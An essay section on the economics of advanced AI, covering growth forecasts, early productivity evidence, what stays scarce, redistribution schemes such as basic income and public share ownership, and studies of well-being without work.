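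### Why economists disagree about explosive growth

The lowest forecasts mostly concern the next ten years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, and probably by less than 0.53%. He argues that many tasks are hard for AI to learn because they depend on context and have no clear measure of success. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, according to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026). If either figure is right, AI will do very little to make goods abundant by the mid-2030s. We can infer little about the 2040s from either figure, because by then AI may be doing tasks that these estimates leave out.

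Jones and Tonetti look further ahead with a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research, and the extra ideas speed up further automation. If automation continues at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite in theory before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But this version starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual US rate since then, so the economy would first have to catch up with the model's path.

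Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a far more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, AI that automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (growth without limit, in the model) within six years.

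Both models allow for bottlenecks and for an explosion. They differ mainly in how soon machines get round the slow tasks, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also suggests. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on history. The share of tasks that people still do initially shrinks by 1.7% a year in their slower version, which would halve it in about 40 years, and by 4% a year in their faster version, which would halve it in about 17. Davidson and colleagues base their pace on recent AI progress. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti allow, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

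Other economists use paths between these extremes. In one of the AGI scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), growth settles at 18% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a path on which growth climbs steadily from about 2% to 18% by 2045 and stays there. That would multiply output by roughly 35 by the end of 2055, more than enough for the scenario's middle stage to begin.

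History supports the slower models, since earlier machines didn't produce explosive growth. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s without being 100 million times as productive. But those computers still needed people to decide what to do with them, and AI might take over those decisions. Jones thinks growth could well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

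### What has happened so far

The price of a fixed amount of AI ability has fallen about tenfold a year, according to Forethought's 2025 paper, discussed earlier. Better chips can explain only a small part of this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes nearly six years. More efficient models and software must account for most of the rest. Customers don't necessarily spend less as a result, because many switch to more capable models and give them longer tasks. This is how daily spending on coding agents at OpenAI could rise so steeply while AI was getting cheaper.

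Software is the best place to look for an early effect of AI on output, because AI is already good at writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. However, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

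Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a human bottleneck, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. In the earlier example with two equally weighted tasks, that would lower the maximum gain in output from 100% to 26%. A developer still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it when it fails. But total app use may have stayed flat simply because people have only so many hours to spend on apps.

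AI may explain only part of the increase in releases. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT appeared had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, perhaps because other tools had made it easier to publish updates.

Outside software, many firms have tried AI and seen little benefit. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, from October 2025, cites a Gallup survey in which 19% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, and an MIT report in which 95% of 52 organisations had seen no return on their AI projects. The MIT sample is small, and the tools have improved a lot since. Growiec and colleagues suggest that firms need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and that productivity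 often dips before it rises. If so, weak results in the first few years are poor evidence of the eventual gain.

The figures for the whole American economy are better, but hard to attribute to AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% from July to September. Quarterly figures vary too much for a single quarter to prove anything. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* reports an annualised rise of 4.9% in the same quarter of 2025, yet productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

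Over a longer period, productivity growth has improved, averaging 2.2% a year since late 2019 compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs found most of the pickup in technology and related industries, where AI is especially useful, but thought it premature to credit AI with all of it. The timing is another reason for doubt. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) show that growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI was improving rapidly. Even if AI had caused the whole rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, 30 years at the higher rate would leave output per hour only 23% above where it would otherwise have been. AI would have to speed up growth far more to produce abundance on the scale of the middle stage.

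## What would stay scarce, and who would receive the rest?

Even if AI sped up growth and output rose about 17-fold in 30 years, some things would stay scarce because their supply doesn't depend on how much factories can make. People who own no machines and can no longer sell their work would have no claim on the extra output unless somebody gave them one.

### What factories cannot multiply

Robots can build more houses, and a city that lets builders replace four-storey blocks with twelve-storey ones gets three times as many homes on the same land. But it still can't put everyone a short walk from the same park. So far, though, land has not become a bigger part of the economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, much less than in the distant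 past. They think this share may stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100% if civilisation fills the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Rank is scarce by definition, since only one person in ten can be in the top tenth. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying such needs puts them above others. He thought humanity might meet the absolute needs within a century, but the relative ones might have no limit. Living standards in rich countries have since risen about as much as he predicted, and people there still compete hard for houses near good schools.

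In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional good" for something whose value to its owner depends on how many other people have it. A quiet beach stops being quiet once everybody can afford to go there. A degree is less help in getting a good job once every applicant has one, so students study for longer without gaining an advantage over each other. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A post-scarcity society could meet everyone's absolute needs and still contain many people who feel that they are losing.

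Human attention is limited too, since a day has 24 hours however rich people become. The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that abundance will change which kind of scarcity matters. As ordinary goods get cheaper, he expects people to spend more on a "relational sector" of goods and services that they value partly because a human provides them. His example is Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas per shop and cutting back on automation. Its chief executive says small touches such as handwritten notes on cups get customers to stay longer.

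However, attention in general may not be very scarce in a world without jobs. If everybody spent two hours a day teaching, nursing or listening to someone else, everybody could receive two hours of attention. The attention of particular people, such as a famous singer, would stay scarce and is another positional good.

The last limit is the supply of energy, matter and computing power. Providing everyone with food, housing and medical care would take only a tiny part of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The limit therefore matters mainly for wants that have no natural ceiling, such as wanting to run as many computer simulations as possible.

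### When cheap goods make land dearer

A household that spends less on cheap goods has more left to bid for scarce ones, and so do its neighbours. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this raises rents. The model has an automated good, a good in fixed supply (such as well-placed land) and everything else. The total rent on the fixed good is

R = (β/γ)(M − E),

where M is the economy's total resources, E is the part that goes into making automated goods, and β/γ is how much people spend on the fixed good for each dollar they spend on everything else.

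Let M be 100 and β/γ be 1. If automated goods cost 60, the rent is 40. If automation cuts their cost to 10, the rent rises to 90, although the amount of land hasn't changed. Tenants now pay much less for clothes and software, but more than twice as much for their homes.

Rents don't have to rise, because people may buy more when prices fall. If automated goods fall to a sixth of their price and people buy six times as many, E is still 60 and the rent stays at 40. If they buy eight times as many, E rises to 80 and the rent falls to 20. The rent therefore depends on total spending on automated goods. People are unlikely to eat six times as much when food gets cheaper, but so far they have bought much more AI as its price fell. AI might therefore hold rents down for a while, then push them up once people have as much of it as they want.

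Song used AI tools for much of the mathematics and says the proofs still need a final human check. The rent formula is easy to verify, though, because in the model, resources that don't go into automated goods go to everything else, and people spend on the fixed good in constant proportion to everything else. The assumptions are a bigger worry, because the model has only one fixed good and leaves out competition for status, which could push rents higher.

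Computing power may or may not stay scarce. In Song's simulations, the owners of a fixed stock of chips lose almost all their rent if people want only a limited amount of AI and better software lets the same chips supply it. If people always want at least as much AI as the chips can supply, the owners keep earning rent indefinitely.

Who benefits from rising rents depends on who owns the scarce things. A family that owns its home breaks even, because it in effect pays the higher rent to itself, while a tenant is worse off. In Song's model, a person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power and their share of the fixed asset. Dividing land more equally usually makes access more equal, but it can make access less equal if the people with the most land have the least money.

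### Could population growth absorb the surplus?

Over 30 years, ordinary births aren't a serious threat to abundance, despite the old objection that population will grow until the surplus is gone. If the population grew by 3% a year, which is very fast, it would be 2.4 times as large after 30 years, and 17-fold growth in output would still leave each person about seven times as rich.

The objection is stronger over centuries, because growth in output must eventually slow on a finite planet. A population that grows by 1% a year becomes a thousand times as large in about 700 years. Trammell and Patel point out that equality could encourage population growth. Today, parents who have many children leave each of them a smaller inheritance. If governments capped inequality permanently, large families would be at little disadvantage, and the groups with the highest birthrates would gradually make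 up more of the population.

The problem would become urgent if people could run as software, because a mind could then copy itself as fast as computers became available. A population that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Suppose a country of a million people shares a fixed sum equally, and one of them makes 999 copies, each with its own right to a share. The combined income of that person and the copies rises almost a thousandfold, while everyone else loses only 0.1%. Everyone therefore has a reason to copy themselves, and if many do, each share shrinks until it barely covers the cost of running a mind.

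A government could prevent this by making copies divide the original person's share, or by limiting copying. The scenario puts uploading in its last stage, so the problem would mostly not arise in the middle stage. But AI systems are already easy to copy, so the problem would arise much sooner if the law gave each of them a claim to income.

### Seventeen times the output, unevenly divided

*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Trammell, puts labour's share of income at roughly 60%. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. This split has been surprisingly stable through the automation since the Industrial Revolution, but it would probably change if machines could do nearly everything.

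The table uses the same imaginary country, with a constant population, output of $50,000 per person and growth of 10% a year. It gives incomes per person if labour's share has fallen to 5% by the date in the first column.

| Date | Output | Wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (labour's share is 60%) | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| After 10 years | $130,000 | $6,500 | $123,000 |
| After 20 years | $336,000 | $16,800 | $320,000 |
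| After 30 years | $872,000 | $43,600 | $829,000 |

After 30 years, total wages are about 45% higher than today, even though workers get a much smaller share of output. Capital income is about 41 times as high. If the government takes another 5% of output and divides it equally, each person gets $43,600, about 87% of today's output per person. A tax of just over 5% on capital income would pay for this, and capital owners would still receive 39 times as much capital income as today.

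The hardest years for distribution could come early, when machines have replaced most workers but the economy isn't yet very rich. Output has to rise 12-fold before 5% of it equals what workers earn now, which takes 26 years at 10% annual growth. If labour's share collapsed within ten years, total wages would fall by 78%, and a payout of 5% of output would give each person only $6,500. To replace the $23,500 per person in lost wages, the government would have to hand out about 18% of output.

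Total wages could rise by 45% while most people earned nothing and a few surgeons, performers and electricians earned a lot. But if Imas is right that people will spend much more on services from other people, labour's share might fall only to 20%, and total wages would be almost six times as high as today.

The $43,600 payout may not buy what $43,600 buys now. Food, software and furniture would probably be far cheaper, but if natural resources still earned 5% of income, their rent would also come to $43,600 per person. The whole payout would only just cover the rent on an average share of the country's land and resources. People could live on much less land than that, since farms and factories use most of it, but a payout that looks generous might still not cover a home in a popular city.

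Somebody also has to vote for the tax. It would cost the owners very little compared with what they had gained, but they still might not agree to it.

### Taxes and basic income

The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, an equal, unconditional cash payment to everyone. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) lists Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted one, and cite studies, including a German randomised trial published in 2025, that generally find little reduction in work. Such trials provide little evidence on how to fund a basic income when most people have no wages to tax.

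A payment also has to keep up with the economy. If the government fixed it at $43,600 and output kept growing by 10% a year, the payment would fall from 5% of output to 0.5% in 24 years. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying the payment to total capital income. They also predict that the owners of capital would lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

Governments could raise the money by taxing AI use, capital or consumption. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might work for a time, but Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income as it becomes plentiful, while chips and robots earn a growing one. A tax on capital would therefore keep raising revenue for longer. A tax on consumption discourages investment less, and some economists favour it for the transition, but it would raise too little if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than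 human consumption.

Investors can avoid a capital tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal amounts of capital, until one raises its tax and investors send all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as its neighbour after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. Robots would also make capital easier to move, because a factory that needs no workers can operate almost anywhere. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, but an automated haven might outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

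Land can't move, so a tax on land and other natural resources avoids this problem. But it can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of income. In the example, a tax that took all of it would pay for the whole payout and nothing more. In practice it would raise less, because tax officials would struggle to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation. Still, if cheap goods drive up rents, this tax returns the increase to everyone, whereas a basic income funded from another source partly ends up with landlords.

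Governments could also provide goods and services directly. Trammell and Ho describe "universal basic services", which would add food and housing to the free services that Nordic countries offer now. In Song's model, people are generally at least as well off with cash, because they can choose what to buy, but direct provision is the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum. That seems to justify providing housing where rents rise quickly, but not cheap goods that people could easily buy for themselves.

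### Sharing the capital itself

A government can own shares through a sovereign wealth fund instead of taxing shareholders every year. The fund can pay out the income to the public, as Alaska's does, or spend it on public services, as Norway's does. The economist Giacomo Corneo proposed such a fund for Germany in 2018. Trammell and Ho point out that capital flight is less of a problem for a fund than for a tax, because the fund receives its dividends wherever a company does business or moves.

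The fund would have to reinvest some of its income to keep its share of the economy, so it would need to own more capital than the dividend alone suggests. In the example, a fund that paid out all its income would need to own 5.3% of the country's capital to pay out 5% of output. But other owners would be reinvesting their income, so if the economy grew by 10% a year, the fund's share would halve about every seven years. If capital earned 20% a year, the fund would have to reinvest half its income to keep up, and would need to own 10.5% of all capital to pay the same dividend. The shares would be cheapest to buy early, before their price reflected the coming boom. A later government could also take money from the fund or stop the dividend.

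Universal basic capital goes further and gives each person shares. Growiec and colleagues think this would reduce inequality more reliably than a basic income from capital taxes, because it changes who owns the capital and the payments grow automatically with the capital stock. One proposal they describe would make large firms transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. A firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour spreading shares in AI companies widely, partly as insurance. If AI proves less profitable than investors expect, the shares pay little, but people still have their wages.

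If people can sell the shares in their endowment, many will spend the money or lose it in bad investments, and ownership will become concentrated again. If the law forbids selling, people can't use their capital in an emergency, and the endowment is hard to distinguish from a basic income, apart from any voting rights. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might still prefer to hand out capital instead of cash: people may save too little, widely spread ownership may protect society from a few very powerful owners, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

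The United States already has a very small endowment scheme. A 2025 law created "Trump Accounts", which give newborns $1,000 to invest. If each account grew 17-fold, as the economy does in the example, it would be worth about $17,000 after 30 years, or 2% of one year's output per person. A commenter on the 2024 essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* called the amount trivial but the direction "surprisingly insightful".

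A fourth idea is to share out computing power. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. If chips became so plentiful that they earned no rent, these shares would be nearly worthless. People would also need to be able to sell their shares, since some would want housing more than computing power.

As Growiec and colleagues describe it, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have countries agree to cap the production of robots and chips and keep AI-run industry in special zones. Companies would bid for permits to build, and each government would share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". In economic terms, this is a capital tax that pays for a basic income, but it is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. The plan relies on an international agreement,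 and a tight cap would slow the growth that makes the dividend valuable.

These schemes can be combined. In this scenario, a mixture of land taxes and early public ownership of shares looks more robust than a basic income alone, since neither depends on keeping capital in the country. All of them would be easier to start while most people still have wages, savings and some bargaining power.

### Would today's fortunes become permanent?

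Until now, wages have limited how much inequality wealth can create. Trammell and Patel use hammers to explain why. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more tools, each tool earns less and the workers who use them earn more. If robots can swing the hammers, extra capital keeps earning and wages no longer limit inequality.

People would start from very unequal positions. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain much from automation. The fastest-growing companies may also stay closed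 to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

Small differences in saving would then add up. Suppose one family starts with ten times the wealth of another, both earn 10% a year, and the richer family reinvests 80% of its income while the poorer reinvests 60%. Their fortunes grow by 8% and 6% a year. Over the 95 years of the scenario's middle stage, the gap widens from 10 to 1 to about 59 to 1. A yearly tax of just under 2% on the larger fortune would keep the gap at 10 to 1. Preventing the gap from widening might therefore need only a modest tax, if the richer family couldn't avoid it, but narrowing the gap would take a larger one.

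Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, worries less about the size of the gap than about people being unable to cross it. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he points out that talent is currently hard to buy, which is one reason newcomers with little money can beat rich incumbents. He expects that anyone who can pay for the chips will be able to copy the best AI researcher or AI entrepreneur. People could then no longer rise through their work, and those who owned capital at the start would keep their advantage. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* similarly suggests that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI may have very long-lasting effects.

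Laine thinks governments are unlikely to undo this. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes past large reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But those societies needed people to work and invest, so they had a reason to let people keep much of what they earned. Trammell and Patel argue that this reason largely disappears when machines do the work, so a democracy might find redistribution easier than before. Rich countries already make large payments to people whose labour is worth little in the market, above all the elderly.

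Scott Alexander thinks people worry too much about a few oligarchs capturing everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he argues that such futures are a "tiny shoreline" between disaster and plenty for all, and that even in them some of the rich would give enough away. Dario Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander half-jokingly concludes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

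Laine calculates that American billionaires would need to become roughly 70,000 times as rich before 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth $500,000. That might happen in a runaway expansion into space. If their wealth instead grew 17-fold, as the economy does in the scenario's middle stage, 1% of it would give each person a single payment of about $125. If it grew 41-fold, along with capital income, the payment would be about $300. So Alexander may be right about galaxies, but over the scenario's first few decades people would need tax-funded payments or shares of their own.

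Another problem, raised by readers of Astral Codex Ten, is that politics alone would determine the incomes of people without bargaining power. A government could halve the payments of citizens whose views it disliked, and they couldn't strike. One reader replied that if today's political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, nobody has reason to expect the law to protect their shares either. But courts could go on enforcing property rights even if voters lost influence. Many countries have protected property without being democratic.

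Others doubt that ownership would survive. *On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that people will trade AI shares for galaxies to a lack of imagination. Owners could also lose what they have without violence. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the law so complex and full of loopholes that other nobles lose their position by due process. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. The most important one here is that the legal system stays much the same while almost everything else changes.

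How much permanent inequality would matter depends on what people want. In the discussion of Laine's essay, one commenter said there isn't much someone can do with a whole planet that they can't do with half of one. Another replied that twice the resources might let him live twice as long, and a third expected money to buy intelligence, health and energy once people could modify themselves. In the middle stage, before such modification is possible, a person with $100,000 a year and a billionaire would have similar bodies and lifespans. The gap between them would matter much more in the last stage, when wealth could buy a better mind.

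### Countries that own little AI

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could combine imported machines with plentiful labour. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. Each country's income would then depend largely on how much capital it owned to begin with.

Natural resources would help some poor countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the workforce. But only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, so even a complete monopoly on them would not make poor countries rich relative to other countries. Poor countries also don't own all the resources in their territory. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to Trammell and Patel.

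If output in a poor country rose 17-fold and labour's share fell from 60% to 5%, while foreigners owned 80% of its capital throughout, residents' share of output would fall from 68% to 24%. Their income would still rise about sixfold, but that is only about a third of the increase in output. In Growiec and colleagues' framework, inequality within such a country could even fall, because the largest incomes go to people who live elsewhere.

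The value of AI already goes mostly to a few companies in rich countries, while poorer countries supply minerals and badly paid data work, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* points out. National redistribution wouldn't change that, since an American basic income would go to Americans. Laine warns of a "global caste system based on country of birth". Rich countries would also have less reason to accept immigrants if they no longer needed workers.

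Sharing across borders would greatly raise the incomes of the poorest people. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person. If it rose 17-fold, sharing 5% of it equally would give everyone about $12,000 a year, far more than most people in the poorest countries earn today. But Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax.

Poorer countries have some options that don't depend on generosity. They could use public funds to buy shares in foreign AI and robotics companies while the shares are still affordable, though the poorest countries have little money to invest. They could tax foreign firms' sales to their residents, which is harder to avoid than a tax on profits. They could also renegotiate who owns their minerals and land. A small country would find it hard to insist on such terms alone, because a company with mobile factories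 could threaten to build in a neighboring country instead.

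## Would people live well without needing to work?

A dividend can replace a wage, but a job also gives people colleagues, a reason to get up and the sense that somebody needs them. The worry about shallow redundancy, the loss of jobs, is that people in a post-scarcity society might therefore be rich but miserable. Deep redundancy would also remove the practical reason for what people do for themselves and their families. The Independent quotes Bostrom as saying that, at technological maturity, parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they looked after it themselves.

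The scenario's middle stage mainly raises the first problem, and its last stage the second. Companionship is an exception, because a machine can become a better listener than your friends without any advance in biology. People could therefore stop needing each other for advice and comfort long before anything replaces exercise. In the Clearer Thinking interview, the host, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but says this isn't true of all her friends.

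### Money without work

In a trial in Texas and Illinois, two non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The participants were aged 21 to 40. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that people who received it worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were about four percentage points less likely to have a job. They spent the extra time mostly on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

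Recipients had higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but the difference was gone by the third. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly short-lived improvement in stress, and no improvement in mental health after the first year.

The trial is weak evidence about life without work, because recipients cut their hours by only about 5% and knew the money would stop. It is some evidence against the hope that people with more free time will take up study or exercise of their own accord. On this evidence, somebody would have to build Bostrom's culture of leisure deliberately.

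A German trial had much better results. A charity paid €1,200 a month for three years to 107 people who lived alone on below-average incomes, and researchers compared them with 1,580 similar people. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to above about two thirds of it. Their sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations. They also slept more and spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends. Nearly all of the gain on a combined index of mental health and well-being remained 18 months after the payments ended.

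Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments did more because each recipient controlled the whole sum, whereas the American money went to households averaging three people. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance. Only 107 people received the German money, so the real difference between the countries may well be smaller than it appears. The benefits also didn't fade in every American study. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), a randomised trial among Black women in Georgia, found that recipients still slept better and had less mental distress after two years.

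DW reports that the German recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week, though they were more likely than the control group to change jobs or start studying. Bohmann and colleagues think continuing to work probably helped, since a job provides a structure for the day, social contact, shared purpose and status as well as income. So the trial is good evidence that financial security helps people who have jobs, but it didn't test whether they would have been as happy if the jobs had disappeared.

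Lottery winners are a better match for the scenario in one respect, because they keep their money for good. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people whose prizes differed only by chance. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign of the effect fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

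The lottery effect is less than a tenth of the German one, although the German recipients got only €43,200 each in total. This may be partly because winners spread a prize over decades. Few of the prizes were large enough to live on for life, so most of these winners can't show what happens when people no longer need a job. Winners also become richer than their neighbours, whereas in the middle stage everyone gets richer together. If some of the winners' satisfaction comes from being ahead of other people, people in the middle stage won't get that part.

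### Unemployment and retirement

Unemployed and retired people both live without a job, but they feel very differently about it. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed Germans over many years and found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people in work, but became substantially more satisfied when they retired. *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (Marginal Revolution, 2014) puts the rise at about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, roughly twice what newlyweds gain. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before, according to an earlier version of the study (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011).

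When unemployed people retire, their life satisfaction tends to rise, even though they have no more work to do than before. Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to society expecting people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. The rise was larger for men than for women, which fits this explanation if men feel more pressure to work. Retirement also ends job applications and rejections, so relief from the shame of not having a job may not fully explain the rise.

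This is the most encouraging evidence for the scenario, because nobody would expect a 30-year-old to have a job in a society where machines did all the work. But that expectation might take a generation to disappear. While half the population still had jobs, the other half could be ashamed as well as short of money.

Retirement can also increase people's sense of purpose. Comparing retirees with people who still work can mislead, because the two groups often differ in other ways, such as health. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) avoided this problem by using Social Security incentives, which make people more likely to retire for reasons unrelated to their sense of purpose. In their panel of 8,113 Americans, retirement led to a sizable increase in purpose, mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status who had left jobs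 they disliked.

The experience of today's pensioners is probably better evidence about the first generation to stop working than about the second. Pensioners can look back on a career, and many spent decades making friends at work and developing interests they lacked time for. Somebody born in 2060 would never have had a bad job to escape from, and would need other ways to make friends, develop interests and have something to look back on.

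### Pleasure and games

No experiment can test deep redundancy, so the case for a good life under it is philosophical. Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he told Clearer Thinking might be the single most important thing, however trite it sounds. He adds richer experiences, such as understanding a truth or contemplating something beautiful. Nobody needs a practical reason to enjoy these, and some stay enjoyable however often they are repeated. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

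People who think they love an activity for its own sake may love it partly because it makes them useful. Arena Magazine notes that Bostrom himself found that many such activities lose their appeal once a person's help makes no difference. For example, cooking for friends is less satisfying if they would all have preferred a dinner made by a machine.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a deep utopia couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and offers a theory of meaning under which it would be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure could make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so we can't tell whether the trade is worth making.

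Games give people something to do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a golf club, so a machine that drops it in doesn't help. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. People could choose any goal and make achieving it without help part of the goal. Chess is a reassuring example, since millions of people still play it decades after computers became unbeatable.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive full knowledge. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would only show who had missed the fewest sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one. These are problems for the last stage, because in the middle stage athletes still have ordinary bodies and nobody can predict their performance that well.

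A more basic objection is that the golfer's purpose is fake, because nothing depends on where the ball goes. Danger would make it more real, and Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. Astral Codex Ten likes this idea more than any other in the book but asks what should happen if the dying climber changes his mind and calls for help. If rescuers come, the danger was never real, but if they don't, society is letting people die to make leisure more meaningful.

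### Being needed by other people

Bostrom thinks people can have real purposes even in a solved world, because they care about each other. If you want your friend to be happy, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, nobody else can do it for you. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked a friend to speak, and they may be disappointed to learn he put no thought into it. Similarly, a community that sent robots to perform its rituals wouldn't have kept up its traditions. Bostrom expects people to notice such "quiet values" more once the urgent problems are gone.

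Astral Codex Ten calls some of this "a little gimmicky". Suppose Alice arranges to be sad unless Bob climbs Everest. She has done some good by giving Bob a reason to climb it, but they have invented the problem in order to solve it. The objection is weaker against the wedding speech, because the couple didn't ask for it in order to give their friend something to do. Most people already live largely for relationships like this, and the middle stage would leave far more time for them.

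The bigger threat is that people may stop wanting each other's company, because AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more patient than any human friend. Greenberg says it matters greatly to him whether a companion is conscious. Bostrom suspects that people who grew up with AI companions would stop thinking about whether they are conscious, and that today's dislike of such companions might be a prejudice of older people. If he is right, this source of purpose depends on a preference that could fade within a generation or two, well inside the middle stage.

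### Challenge and steady improvement

In Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky asks why so many utopias sound dull. He argues that life, like a video game, shouldn't always get easier. He thinks machines should take over tedious work to make room for better challenges, and people should take on harder ones as they become more capable. He would also spread improvements over time, because people get used to whatever they have and need something to look forward to.

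Steady improvement suits a normal lifespan better than a very long one. A life that got 2% better every year would be about seven times as good after a century. After a thousand years it would be 400 million times as good, and it is hard to see what that could mean for someone with a human brain. People in the middle stage could have lives that kept improving until they died, but people in the last stage would have to alter their minds for the improvement to continue.

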